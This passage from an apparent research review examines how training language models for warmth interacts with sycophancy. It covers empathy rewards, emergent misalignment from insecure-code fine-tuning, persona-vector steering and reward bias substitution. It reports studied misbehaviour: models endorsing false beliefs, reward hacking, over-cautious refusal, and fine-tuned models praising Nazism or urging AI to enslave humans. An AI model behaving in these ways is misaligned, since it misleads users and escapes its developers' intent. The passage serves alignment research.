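Lower validation may just be lower warmth. ELEPHANT defines emotional validation as reassuring, empathetic language without critique. In one of its examples, a user asks how to stop overthinking when people don't text back, and GPT-4o replies that it is understandable to feel anxious and that the user is not alone. That answer counts as sycophantic on the benchmark, but under the definition of sycophancy used so far it is only warm, because it endorses no false claim and gives no undeserved praise.

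Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They call an answer sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image, and the answer becomes less sound by moving towards it, for example by dropping a needed correction or leaving out a relevant alternative. Warmth and empathy alone do not count. The reply about text messages responds to a cue without making the advice less sound, so it is not sycophantic under this rule. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, and judging whether an answer has become less sound is harder than spotting reassurance.

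A fall in validation on the Reddit posts is better evidence of reduced sycophancy than a fall on open-ended questions, because if the user has treated someone badly, reassurance that never mentions it can mislead. But a model could lower its score on these posts either by keeping the sympathy and adding criticism, as answer A does in the antibiotics example, or by dropping the sympathy and still siding with the user, as answer D does. Only the first is an improvement. Moral sycophancy did not improve, which makes the second harder to dismiss.

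A developer can tell them apart by also testing prompts in which the user describes a feeling but has no false belief and has done nothing wrong. These prompts contain nothing to correct, so if the model validates the user less, it has become less warm. Mohsin and colleagues' reward has no term for warmth, and neither their four measures nor SycophancyEval would detect its loss.

### A reward centred on empathy

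Shi and colleagues added a reinforcement learning experiment to the fine-tuning comparisons described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 prompts from an expanded version of EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations. Each prompt contained a persona, a scenario and a user message. The model wrote a short analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply.

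Another language model, GLM-4-9B-chat, judged three aspects of empathy from 1 to 5: whether the analysis understood the user's point of view ($e_1$), whether the reply was warm and well expressed ($e_2$), and whether it met the user's unspoken need ($e_3$). The same judge gave a quality score $b$ for effectiveness, clarity, efficiency, objectivity and accuracy. With the empathy scores rescaled and $L$ as the length in tokens, the reward is

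$$R = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{e_1}+\frac{1}{e_2}+\frac{1}{e_3}} + 0.5\,b - 0.001\,\max(0,\; L-768)$$

The first part is a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Rescaled scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 give 0.43, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary average, so the model can't get much reward by sounding warm while misreading the user. The length penalty is small, at most 0.256, because the researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens.

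| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CounselBench, empathy from 1 to 5 | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA, factual recall | 35% | 29% |
| MASK, honesty | 26% | 20% |
| Answers that differ from the user's opinion | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| MedQA, medical questions | 61% | 63% |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 77% | 77% |
| HumanEval, code | 45% | 49% |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 87% | 87% |

Empathy rose, and factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. The drop in factual recall is around 30 more wrong answers on the 500 TriviaQA questions, or about two standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples. The drop in honesty is only seven or eight more failures on MASK's 125 items and could easily be chance. Sycophancy changed by four or five answers out of 900, and the untrained model already sided with the user so often that sycophancy had little room to rise.

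The quality score included accuracy but did not prevent factual recall from getting worse. The judge had no reference answers, and prompts about feelings rarely lead a model to state checkable facts. A reward term can only preserve a trait that varies among the sampled answers. If none of the eight answers in a GRPO group contains a factual error, the accuracy score adds nothing to the comparison, whatever its weight.

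It is also unclear whether the empathy term caused the losses. Shi and colleagues trained one model once, and did not train a comparison model on the same prompts with only the quality and length terms. Such a model would have served the same purpose as the neutral control they rightly added to the earlier fine-tuning work. Without it, the fall on TriviaQA could come from any reinforcement learning on emotional conversations, or from more conversational answers that fail an exact-match test.

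This reward does not penalise agreement with a false belief. Shi and colleagues conclude that training has to target such agreement explicitly, and they leave to future work rewards that combine empathy with correctness or penalise such agreement.

### The missing joint experiment

No published experiment appears to have rewarded warmth and penalised sycophancy in the same training run. Shapira and colleagues worked out the theory for one, deriving the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy constant, but did not train a policy with it.

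A proposal with a similar purpose shows how a badly chosen penalty could defeat the aim. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests subtracting a "sycophancy penalty" from a reward for helpfulness:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sim}(E(x), E(y)) - \tau\big)$$

Here $E$ is a sentiment model that turns a text into a vector, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the user's message and the answer. The paper suggests $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$ as theoretical starting values, so the penalty can't exceed 0.07. But the penalty measures whether the answer's emotional tone resembles the user's, not whether the answer endorses a false claim. In the antibiotics example, it would probably penalise A, which responds to a hard week with sadness and then corrects the error, and it might spare D, which cheerfully confirms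 that antibiotics will work. Training would then push the model away from A, the answer the developer wants.

The warmth term also needs to be chosen carefully. Shi and colleagues asked people to compare the empathy of paired answers and checked how often automatic scores matched their judgements. The score that Ibrahim and colleagues used to track warmth matched only 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a few handwritten examples, "Just OK." scored 0.187, higher than a long sympathetic reply at 0.091. Ibrahim and colleagues' findings don't depend on this score, because human raters also confirmed that their models were warmer, but training a policy to maximise it might make the policy curt.

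Shi and colleagues also trained small empathy scorers on about 45,000 texts. They trained one on contrastive data to rank more empathetic rewrites of a response above less empathetic ones. Its rankings matched people's judgements 78% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o's did. Some of the test pairs had similar length and content, and a warmth reward needs pairs like these if it is to measure only warmth. None of the pairs included answers that endorsed a false belief, so we can't tell from this test whether the scorer would prefer B to A.

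A joint experiment would need prompts that contain both a feeling and a false belief, so that a group of sampled answers could include all four combinations of warmth and sycophancy. It would also need four rewards that use warmth alone, the sycophancy penalty alone, both, or neither, with the same prompts and the same length and quality terms. If the penalty works as intended, the model trained with both should be about as warm as the warmth-only model when the user states no belief, and should endorse fewer false beliefs when the user states one.

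## Why training on one trait can change traits that were never rewarded

Even accurate reward terms for warmth and sycophancy would score only the answers to the training prompts. A trait can still change on other prompts because the model has learned something broader than the training examples require.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) give a clear example involving sycophancy. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. In some training examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always correct, so the assistant always confirmed it.

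Training improved the model's mathematics, including on remainder problems, which the data never explicitly mentioned. But the model also confirmed wrong answers more often in mathematics and, to a lesser degree, on questions about capital cities and medical advice. The researchers counted only questions the model answered correctly when asked directly. The size of the effect varied widely between runs.

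Two rules fit this dataset equally well: confirm an answer only if it is correct, and confirm every answer. Cleaning the labels would not have helped because they had no errors, and reweighting the rewards would not have helped because training had only one objective, which both rules fully satisfied. Adding examples of users proposing wrong answers might have helped, but a developer would have to suspect sycophancy before thinking to add them.

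### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, the traits that changed had no obvious connection to the training task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests.

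The fine-tuned model also began to give harmful advice, praise Nazi ideology and write that AI should enslave humans, in reply to harmless questions. The researchers asked eight free-form questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had the original GPT-4o grade the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

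In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class, so the code alone cannot explain the change. The researchers suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, because unrequested vulnerabilities look like an attempt to harm the user.

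A second dataset contained only number sequences. GPT-4o wrote them under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", so they featured numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers removed the instruction from the training data. Models trained on these sequences also became misaligned, mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The effect appeared even in a base model with no post-training, so it does not depend on how developers train chat models.

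### Replications on other models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study's 48 preregistered questions gave a misalignment rate of 6%, so its eight selected questions overstate how often the effect appears. They wrote 240 new test prompts and measured the difference between training on insecure and secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. They also tested twelve open models with up to 671 billion parameters, running each twice. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one.

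Other datasets produce misalignment more often in small models. Betley and colleagues report that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations has produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and that the effect has appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

The two groups disagree about whether stopping early helps. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs with misalignment, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task and was not significantly misaligned. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at the task, and concluded that early stopping was not a simple remedy. A developer can easily check saved versions of a model, but a version that shows no significant change may still have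 changed a little.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B gave mostly aligned answers again after about 40 corrective examples, so spillover that arises quickly may also be quick to reverse, at least in that model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, examined which prompts the misalignment affects. They tested six models, including Qwen3.5-27B, on 822 real user prompts. Before training, they measured how far each model's internal activations for each prompt were from the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Averaging prompts in groups of up to 20 and reporting the best layer make this correlation stronger than it would be for single prompts. But the same analysis of the models before training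 gave only −0.07.

Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent link between harm and a prompt's distance from the training data. Li and colleagues therefore reject the popular view that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. If warmth spreads in the same way, sycophancy should rise most on prompts that resemble the warm training conversations, but no one has tested this.

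### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) offers an explanation. As Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe it, broad misalignment is the solution with the lower training loss. A small invented example shows how a broad change can also need a smaller adjustment to the weights. Suppose a model's log-odds of giving bad advice are

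$$-5 + a + b\,m$$

where $m$ is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for all others. Both $a$ and $b$ start at zero, so the model gives bad advice 0.7% of the time. Training on bad medical advice then raises the medical rate to 95%, which requires $a + b = 8$.

| Solution | $a$ | $b$ | Bad medical advice | Bad advice elsewhere | $a^2+b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by gradient descent | 4 | 4 | 95% | 27% | 32 |
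| Narrow | 0 | 8 | 95% | 0.7% | 64 |

Every training prompt is medical, so each step changes $a$ and $b$ equally. The narrow solution fits the data equally well but no better, and the sum of its squared changes is twice as large.

How much training on one trait changes others depends partly on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, which restricts the update to a small number of directions in the weights, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. When they updated all the weights, only 0.3% were. They argue that LoRA can lower the loss more easily by using an existing "misaligned" direction, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding task without it. But after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, roughly 24% of answers were misaligned, so extra capacity does not always limit the change to the trained task.

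Changing the optimiser's settings may not be enough either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

### Penalising changes on other prompts

A trainer can instead add the missing information to the loss. Let $A$ be a set of prompts on which the model should keep its old behaviour. The loss becomes

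$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In the example, if $A$ contains non-medical prompts, the penalty keeps $a$ near zero and lets $b$ grow. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning is computed on the training prompts, so it limits the intended change as well as unintended ones.

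Azarbal and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with the bad medical advice data. They tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, to test whether a developer can keep a learned behaviour narrow. They compared seven ways of using about 300 examples of good general answers. Simply mixing these examples into the training data did not prevent broad misalignment, and giving them enough weight to prevent it made the model learn the medical task less well.

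The KL penalty gave a better balance than the more elaborate methods, which included projecting task gradients away from the gradients on the good examples and holding the model's internal activations in place. Azarbal and colleagues report that another group independently found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing on the same medical data. One likely reason is that a model can memorise 300 answers, whereas the penalty compares the whole distribution over possible next tokens.

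The prompts used to protect a trait also have to resemble the prompts where it might change. In the GCD experiment, the researchers added examples of the assistant rejecting false claims about capital cities, but these didn't prevent sycophancy on GCD questions. Of the categories they tried, only rejections of wrong GCD answers did.

A KL penalty on factual questions could keep a model accurate there while it becomes warmer in personal conversations. But when a user expresses both sadness and a false belief, the developer wants a warmer answer that still corrects the belief. A KL penalty on such prompts discourages warm, truthful answers as well as warm, sycophantic ones, because it penalizes any change in the model's answers, whichever trait the change affects.

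### Persona vectors

Persona vectors act on traits directly. *Persona vectors: Monitoring and controlling character traits in language models* (2025) introduced them, and Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, set out the calculation. A model answers the same kind of questions under two opposing instructions, one to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and one to avoid it. For every answer, the researchers average the activations $h$ at one layer over the answer's tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two groups:

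$$v = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{y \in D^{+}} h(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{y \in D^{-}} h(y)$$

Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same subtraction for agreement and praise, but sorted answers by their content rather than by the instruction used to produce them.

The vector can help predict how training on a dataset will change the trait. The trainer runs each training answer through the model and computes its projection, $h(y)^{\top} v / \|v\|$, which measures how far the activations lie in the direction of the trait. If the dataset's answers have higher projections than the model's own answers to the same prompts, training on them will probably strengthen the trait. Drake and Eberstadt used a related measure, based on how much a misalignment direction affects the training loss. It ranked four datasets in the same order as the broad misalignment they caused, although a random ranking would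 match that order one time in 24.

A trainer can also use the vector to prevent the shift. Preventative steering adds the vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the unwanted trait, training builds less of it into the weights. A developer training for warmth could add a sycophancy vector while the model learns from warm answers. This would work best if the vector contained no warmth. If the instruction to be sycophantic also made the model friendlier, the vector would supply some of the warmth too, and training would build less of that into the weights.

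### Side effects of steering

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured what else the method changes in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts), and steered against that trait with up to three times the vector. Training without steering brought the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the trait scores under the strongest steering, and the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded without and with it.

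| Model | Sycophancy score | Harmful requests | Hallucination score | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. The hallucination data had apparently made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests, and steering offset most of that damage. Steering against sycophancy had a small effect on refusals, and its direction depended on the test. On Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the HarmBench result did not change, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%.

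Changing the steering strength barely affected general ability. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run.

Subtracting the vector during generation, without fine-tuning the original models, brought both traits below 6%. But this did more harm in one case, when Tang and colleagues steered Llama strongly against hallucination and the coherence of its answers fell to 40%.

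The direction of steering during training also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, with an increase in all three runs. They conclude that removing the direction helps only when it is a shortcut for the task, as with insecure code. Another possible explanation, based on the logic of preventative steering, is that training changes the weights to produce more of the trait when steering suppresses it but the model needs it to fit the data.

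Traits can also interfere when a developer steers two of them together. Zeng and colleagues added two steering vectors at once to Qwen3-8B for all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including sycophancy. Some combinations weakened both traits by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale compared with steering each alone. This happened only when the model showed neither trait strongly by default. In both models they studied, empathy was a default trait and sycophancy was not, but the paired test did not include empathy.

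### Consistency training

Some training methods have an objective that doesn't specify any trait. Consistency training, for example, rewards a model for giving similar answers across samples or versions of a prompt. In one form, the model writes three answers and learns from the one it is most confident in. In another, it learns to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains the user's opinion.

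Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency training methods to models they had first fine-tuned to have a specific fault. In more than 600 runs, emergent misalignment fell 72% of the time and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell 63% of the time. Reliance on accidental correlations was as likely to rise as to fall. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs. They had induced it with the GCD data, in which users always propose correct answers.

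Africa and Mani think sycophancy rose and reward hacking fell because sycophancy was the more consistent fault. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Training a model to agree with itself can reinforce a habit that appears in nearly every answer and weaken one that appears irregularly. In a control, the model learned from a single answer per prompt, with no selection or revision. Reward hacking still fell but sycophancy did not rise, which suggests that selecting or revising answers causes the increase in sycophancy.

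The problem may be smaller for chat models. Across two sizes of Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models but lowered it by 0.2 in instruction-tuned ones. Consistency training may also have a different effect on models without an induced fault. Africa and Mani note that earlier work found it reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers are usually sound when the user gives no opinion. They recommend reducing sycophancy before training for consistency, because an already sycophantic model produces sycophantic training targets.

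The training also raised the average score for complying with harmful requests on another benchmark, StrongREJECT, from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### When developers want the spillover

Developers rely on the same kind of spread when they train good behaviour in a few situations and hope it will appear in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations that reward fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and used them for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of training on standard data only.

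The model with the extra data did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations that others had built independently. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter test, all the extra conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking. That test both replaced standard data with health conversations and rewarded good behaviour in them, so it does not isolate the effect of the conversations themselves.

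Desirable spillover has also appeared in work on sycophancy. After Anthropic trained on relationship scenarios, its models' sycophancy rate fell across personal guidance, though other changes may explain this. Models trained by Mohsin and colleagues accepted fewer wrong answers in a format that was absent from their training data.

How a change spreads does not show whether it is useful generalisation or interference. The GCD training produced both, since the same examples made the model better at remainders and more willing to confirm errors. One test that does not depend on what the trainer wanted is whether the new behaviour meets the standard that made the training answers good. The GCD answers were good because they were correct, so solving a remainder problem passes the test and confirming a wrong answer fails it. Warmth fine-tuning that increases agreement with false beliefs also fails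 if the warm training answers had to be accurate as well as kind.

This test does not work when the training answers are bad. A model that learns to give harmful medical advice and then gives harmful financial advice has followed its examples. People object to the financial advice because it is harmful, and they would object to the medical advice for the same reason.

The training examples may also fit more than one standard. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents, so a developer cannot tell from the fine-tuning data alone which standard a model will learn. A developer training for warmth would have to decide beforehand that the model must stay accurate on prompts outside the training set,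 and measure its accuracy on such prompts.

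## When suppressing one trait shifts pressure to another, and how to test for it

Suppose a reward model favours long answers, and a developer corrects this by subtracting a penalty for length. The trained policy writes shorter answers, but it may also sound more certain, because dropping qualifications shortens the answer and the reward model scores confident answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where a developer removes one bias from a reward and optimisation then exploits a correlated one. The usual tests of such corrections can miss this substitution.

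### Subtracting one trait from a reward

The correction starts with a measurement of how much the reward depends on each trait. Take a fixed set of responses, and let $\Phi$ be the column of trait scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ for a response, such as its length and its sycophancy. The linear reliance of a reward $r$ on these traits is

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

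with both averages taken over the fixed set. These are the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression, without an intercept, of the reward on the trait scores. To remove trait $i$, the developer subtracts its estimated contribution:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the same set, the new reward has zero reliance on trait $i$ and unchanged reliance on the others.

For example, a reward might give one point for warmth and one for sycophancy. On the antibiotics prompt, answer A (warm, corrects the error) then scores 1, B (warm, endorses the error) scores 2, C (cool, corrects the error) scores 0, and D (cool, endorses the error) scores 1. The reward's reliance on each trait is 1, and subtracting the sycophancy part leaves a reward for warmth alone.

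Now suppose that endorsing the error earns a point only in a warm answer, so D scores 0. The reliance on sycophancy is then 0.33 over a set with equal numbers of all four answers, but 1 over a set without D. A developer who used the four-answer set would subtract too little and leave two thirds of B's advantage over A. Reliance therefore depends on the responses as well as on the reward, so the same procedure can succeed with one set and fail with another.

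### The possible outcomes

To classify an edit, Lamparth and colleagues compare the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the edited one. They look at the change in true reward (what the developer actually wants, such as factual accuracy) and at off-target drift in the other spurious traits. A trait is spurious if changing it doesn't affect the true reward when the prompt and the other traits are held fixed.

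| True reward | Other spurious traits stay level | Another spurious trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | success with side effects |
| Stays level | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, or because the trait carried useful information, as length does when an answer needs a long explanation. Repeating the edit at partial strength helps to distinguish these causes. If subtracting, say, 30% of the estimated contribution gives a better policy than no edit, the full edit was too strong. If no fraction helps, the trait probably carried useful information.

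Drift in either direction counts as a side effect under this classification. An edit to response length that also made a model less sycophantic would be a "success with side effects", although most developers would welcome that change. Developers should therefore record the direction of each change as well as its size.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues produced harmful substitution in a full training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general prompts from UltraFeedback and scored its answers with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. From each score they subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens $n(y)$:

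$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, \frac{n(y)}{100}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, and trained four models for 600 steps at each value. Each model answered the TriviaQA questions and gave the probability that each answer was right (its verbalised confidence). To test sycophancy, they asked "Are you sure?" and counted how often a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
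|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (free text) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean verbalised confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost where they started, so the penalty caused the changes. With the penalty, confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction successful.

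The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and falling accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At $\lambda=4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be noise.

The experiment does not establish why accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models score confident answers as better and that the length penalty removes hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found biases towards overconfidence, length and sycophancy in five strong reward models, so suppressing one bias could shift pressure to another. But the experiment did not measure how much the reward depended on confidence in the trained policies' answers, or how often the policies refused.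 Accuracy may also have fallen because a habit of brevity makes the model commit to an answer too early.

Sycophancy did not change significantly, so pressure does not spread to every neighbouring trait. The researchers suggest that the starting model already gave in so often that the rate had little room to rise, but a rate near 60% leaves considerable room. A simpler reading is that the penalty had little effect on this kind of sycophancy. The intervals extend about 6 points either side of each rate, so the test could have missed a small effect.

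The side effect may also differ between models. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty with PPO to three other models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal. Their evidence was a set of examples, not a measured comparison with the unpenalised policy. The demonstration with measured drift covers one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

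### Why a fixed set of responses cannot separate the outcomes

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of responses. They measure, for instance, how often the reward model scores the better of two answers higher, or how strongly its scores correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure of this kind can reliably distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection.

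A score computed on a fixed set of responses can use only their traits, their rewards before and after the edit and, at most, their true rewards. The trained policy also depends on how likely the starting model was to write each response. Replacing the starting model can therefore change the outcome of training while every score stays the same.

In the antibiotics example, the original reward gives one point for warmth and one for sycophancy, the edit removes the point for sycophancy, and $\beta = 0.5$. Two starting models are each warm in 30% of answers and sycophantic in 30%, but they differ in how often both traits appear in the same answer.

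| Starting shares of A, B, C, D | Warmth, original → edited reward | Sycophancy, original → edited reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 60%, 10% | 90% → 76% | 90% → 54% |
| 21%, 9%, 49%, 21% | 76% → 76% | 76% → 30% |

In the top row, warm answers are sycophantic more often than cool ones, so removing the reward for sycophancy also lowers warmth by 14 points. In the bottom row, the traits are independent and warmth does not change. The two developers use the same reward model and make the same edit, and they would get identical results on any fixed benchmark.

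The published proof uses three continuous traits, here called length, confidence and quality. Length is the spurious trait being targeted, confidence is another spurious trait, and quality alone determines the true reward. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the edit removes length from it. In the fixed set, the traits are independent with variance 1. The four starting models are Gaussian, as in the earlier correlation example, and differ only in how length correlates with the other traits. If length has correlation $\rho_c$ with confidence and $\rho_q$ with quality, the edit changes average confidence by $-\rho_c/\beta$ and average true reward by $-\rho_q/\beta$. The table uses $\beta=1$.

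| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The table uses 0.1, but the proof allows any value between 0 and 0.5. Confidence falls in the row for harmful substitution. With $\rho_c = -0.5$, it would rise by the same amount, which is closer to the GRPO result.

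Knowing the true reward does not help, because the developer would know how good each response is but not how often the trained policy will write it. Adding more traits or responses to the benchmark does not solve this problem either.

This proof shows that failures can go undetected, but not how often they do. Fixed-set scores still have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which ten reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from choosing the best of several answers and 0.61 with results from PPO training.

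If the fixed set was sampled from the starting model and the developer knows $\beta$, they can still use it to estimate what the trained policy would do, by weighting each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that are rare in the sample.

Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the reward, which alter the policy without altering any ranking. Subtracting a trait usually changes the scale. Developers can detect this by comparing the spread of the rewards before and after the edit, or correct it by rescaling the edited reward to the original spread.

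### What measuring the trained policies can establish

The remedy is to sample answers from the policy trained under each reward, then measure the average true reward and the average of every listed spurious trait. Lamparth and colleagues show in a short proof that these averages are enough to identify the outcome, because they define the possible outcomes. The test also applies to DPO, since it requires only the two policies' answers.

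In practice, the developer needs a good measure of the true reward and a complete list of spurious traits. The result covers only the traits on the list, so a model that passes tests for length, confidence and sycophancy may still have become evasive. The result also describes averages, so if a model flatters sad users more and other users less, its average sycophancy can stay level while the sad users get worse answers.

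### Two published corrections for length

Full training takes a lot of compute, so Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published methods by selecting among sampled answers instead. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and they kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They used five reward models, with 512 prompts from AlpacaEval (general instructions) and 807 from GSM8K.

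*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts that curve from the scores. Fein and colleagues instead find a direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and remove it.

On AlpacaEval, the calibration curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled the responses to all prompts. But selection compares answers to the same prompt. The table gives the average correlation within prompts, then the length-adjusted win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the edited model's choice to the original's. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

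| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
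| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, the three Skywork models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, although the bias appeared almost gone in the pooled statistic. ODIN's quality head had a similar problem. On GSM8K, all five models still favoured longer answers after calibration, and the accuracy of the Allen model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

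Removing the direction worked better in general but made the Allen model's choices worse on AlpacaEval. The ranking of the two methods needs independent confirmation, because Fein and Lamparth worked on both this method and the re-test, and they ran the calibration only at its default setting, which Huang and colleagues allow users to tune. The finding about pooled correlations depends less on the tuning, because the default setting brought the pooled correlation close to zero.

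The re-tests show that a correction can pass its own test and still lead to worse choices. They did not measure confidence, sycophancy or any other off-target trait, so they cannot distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

### Evidence missing from published corrections

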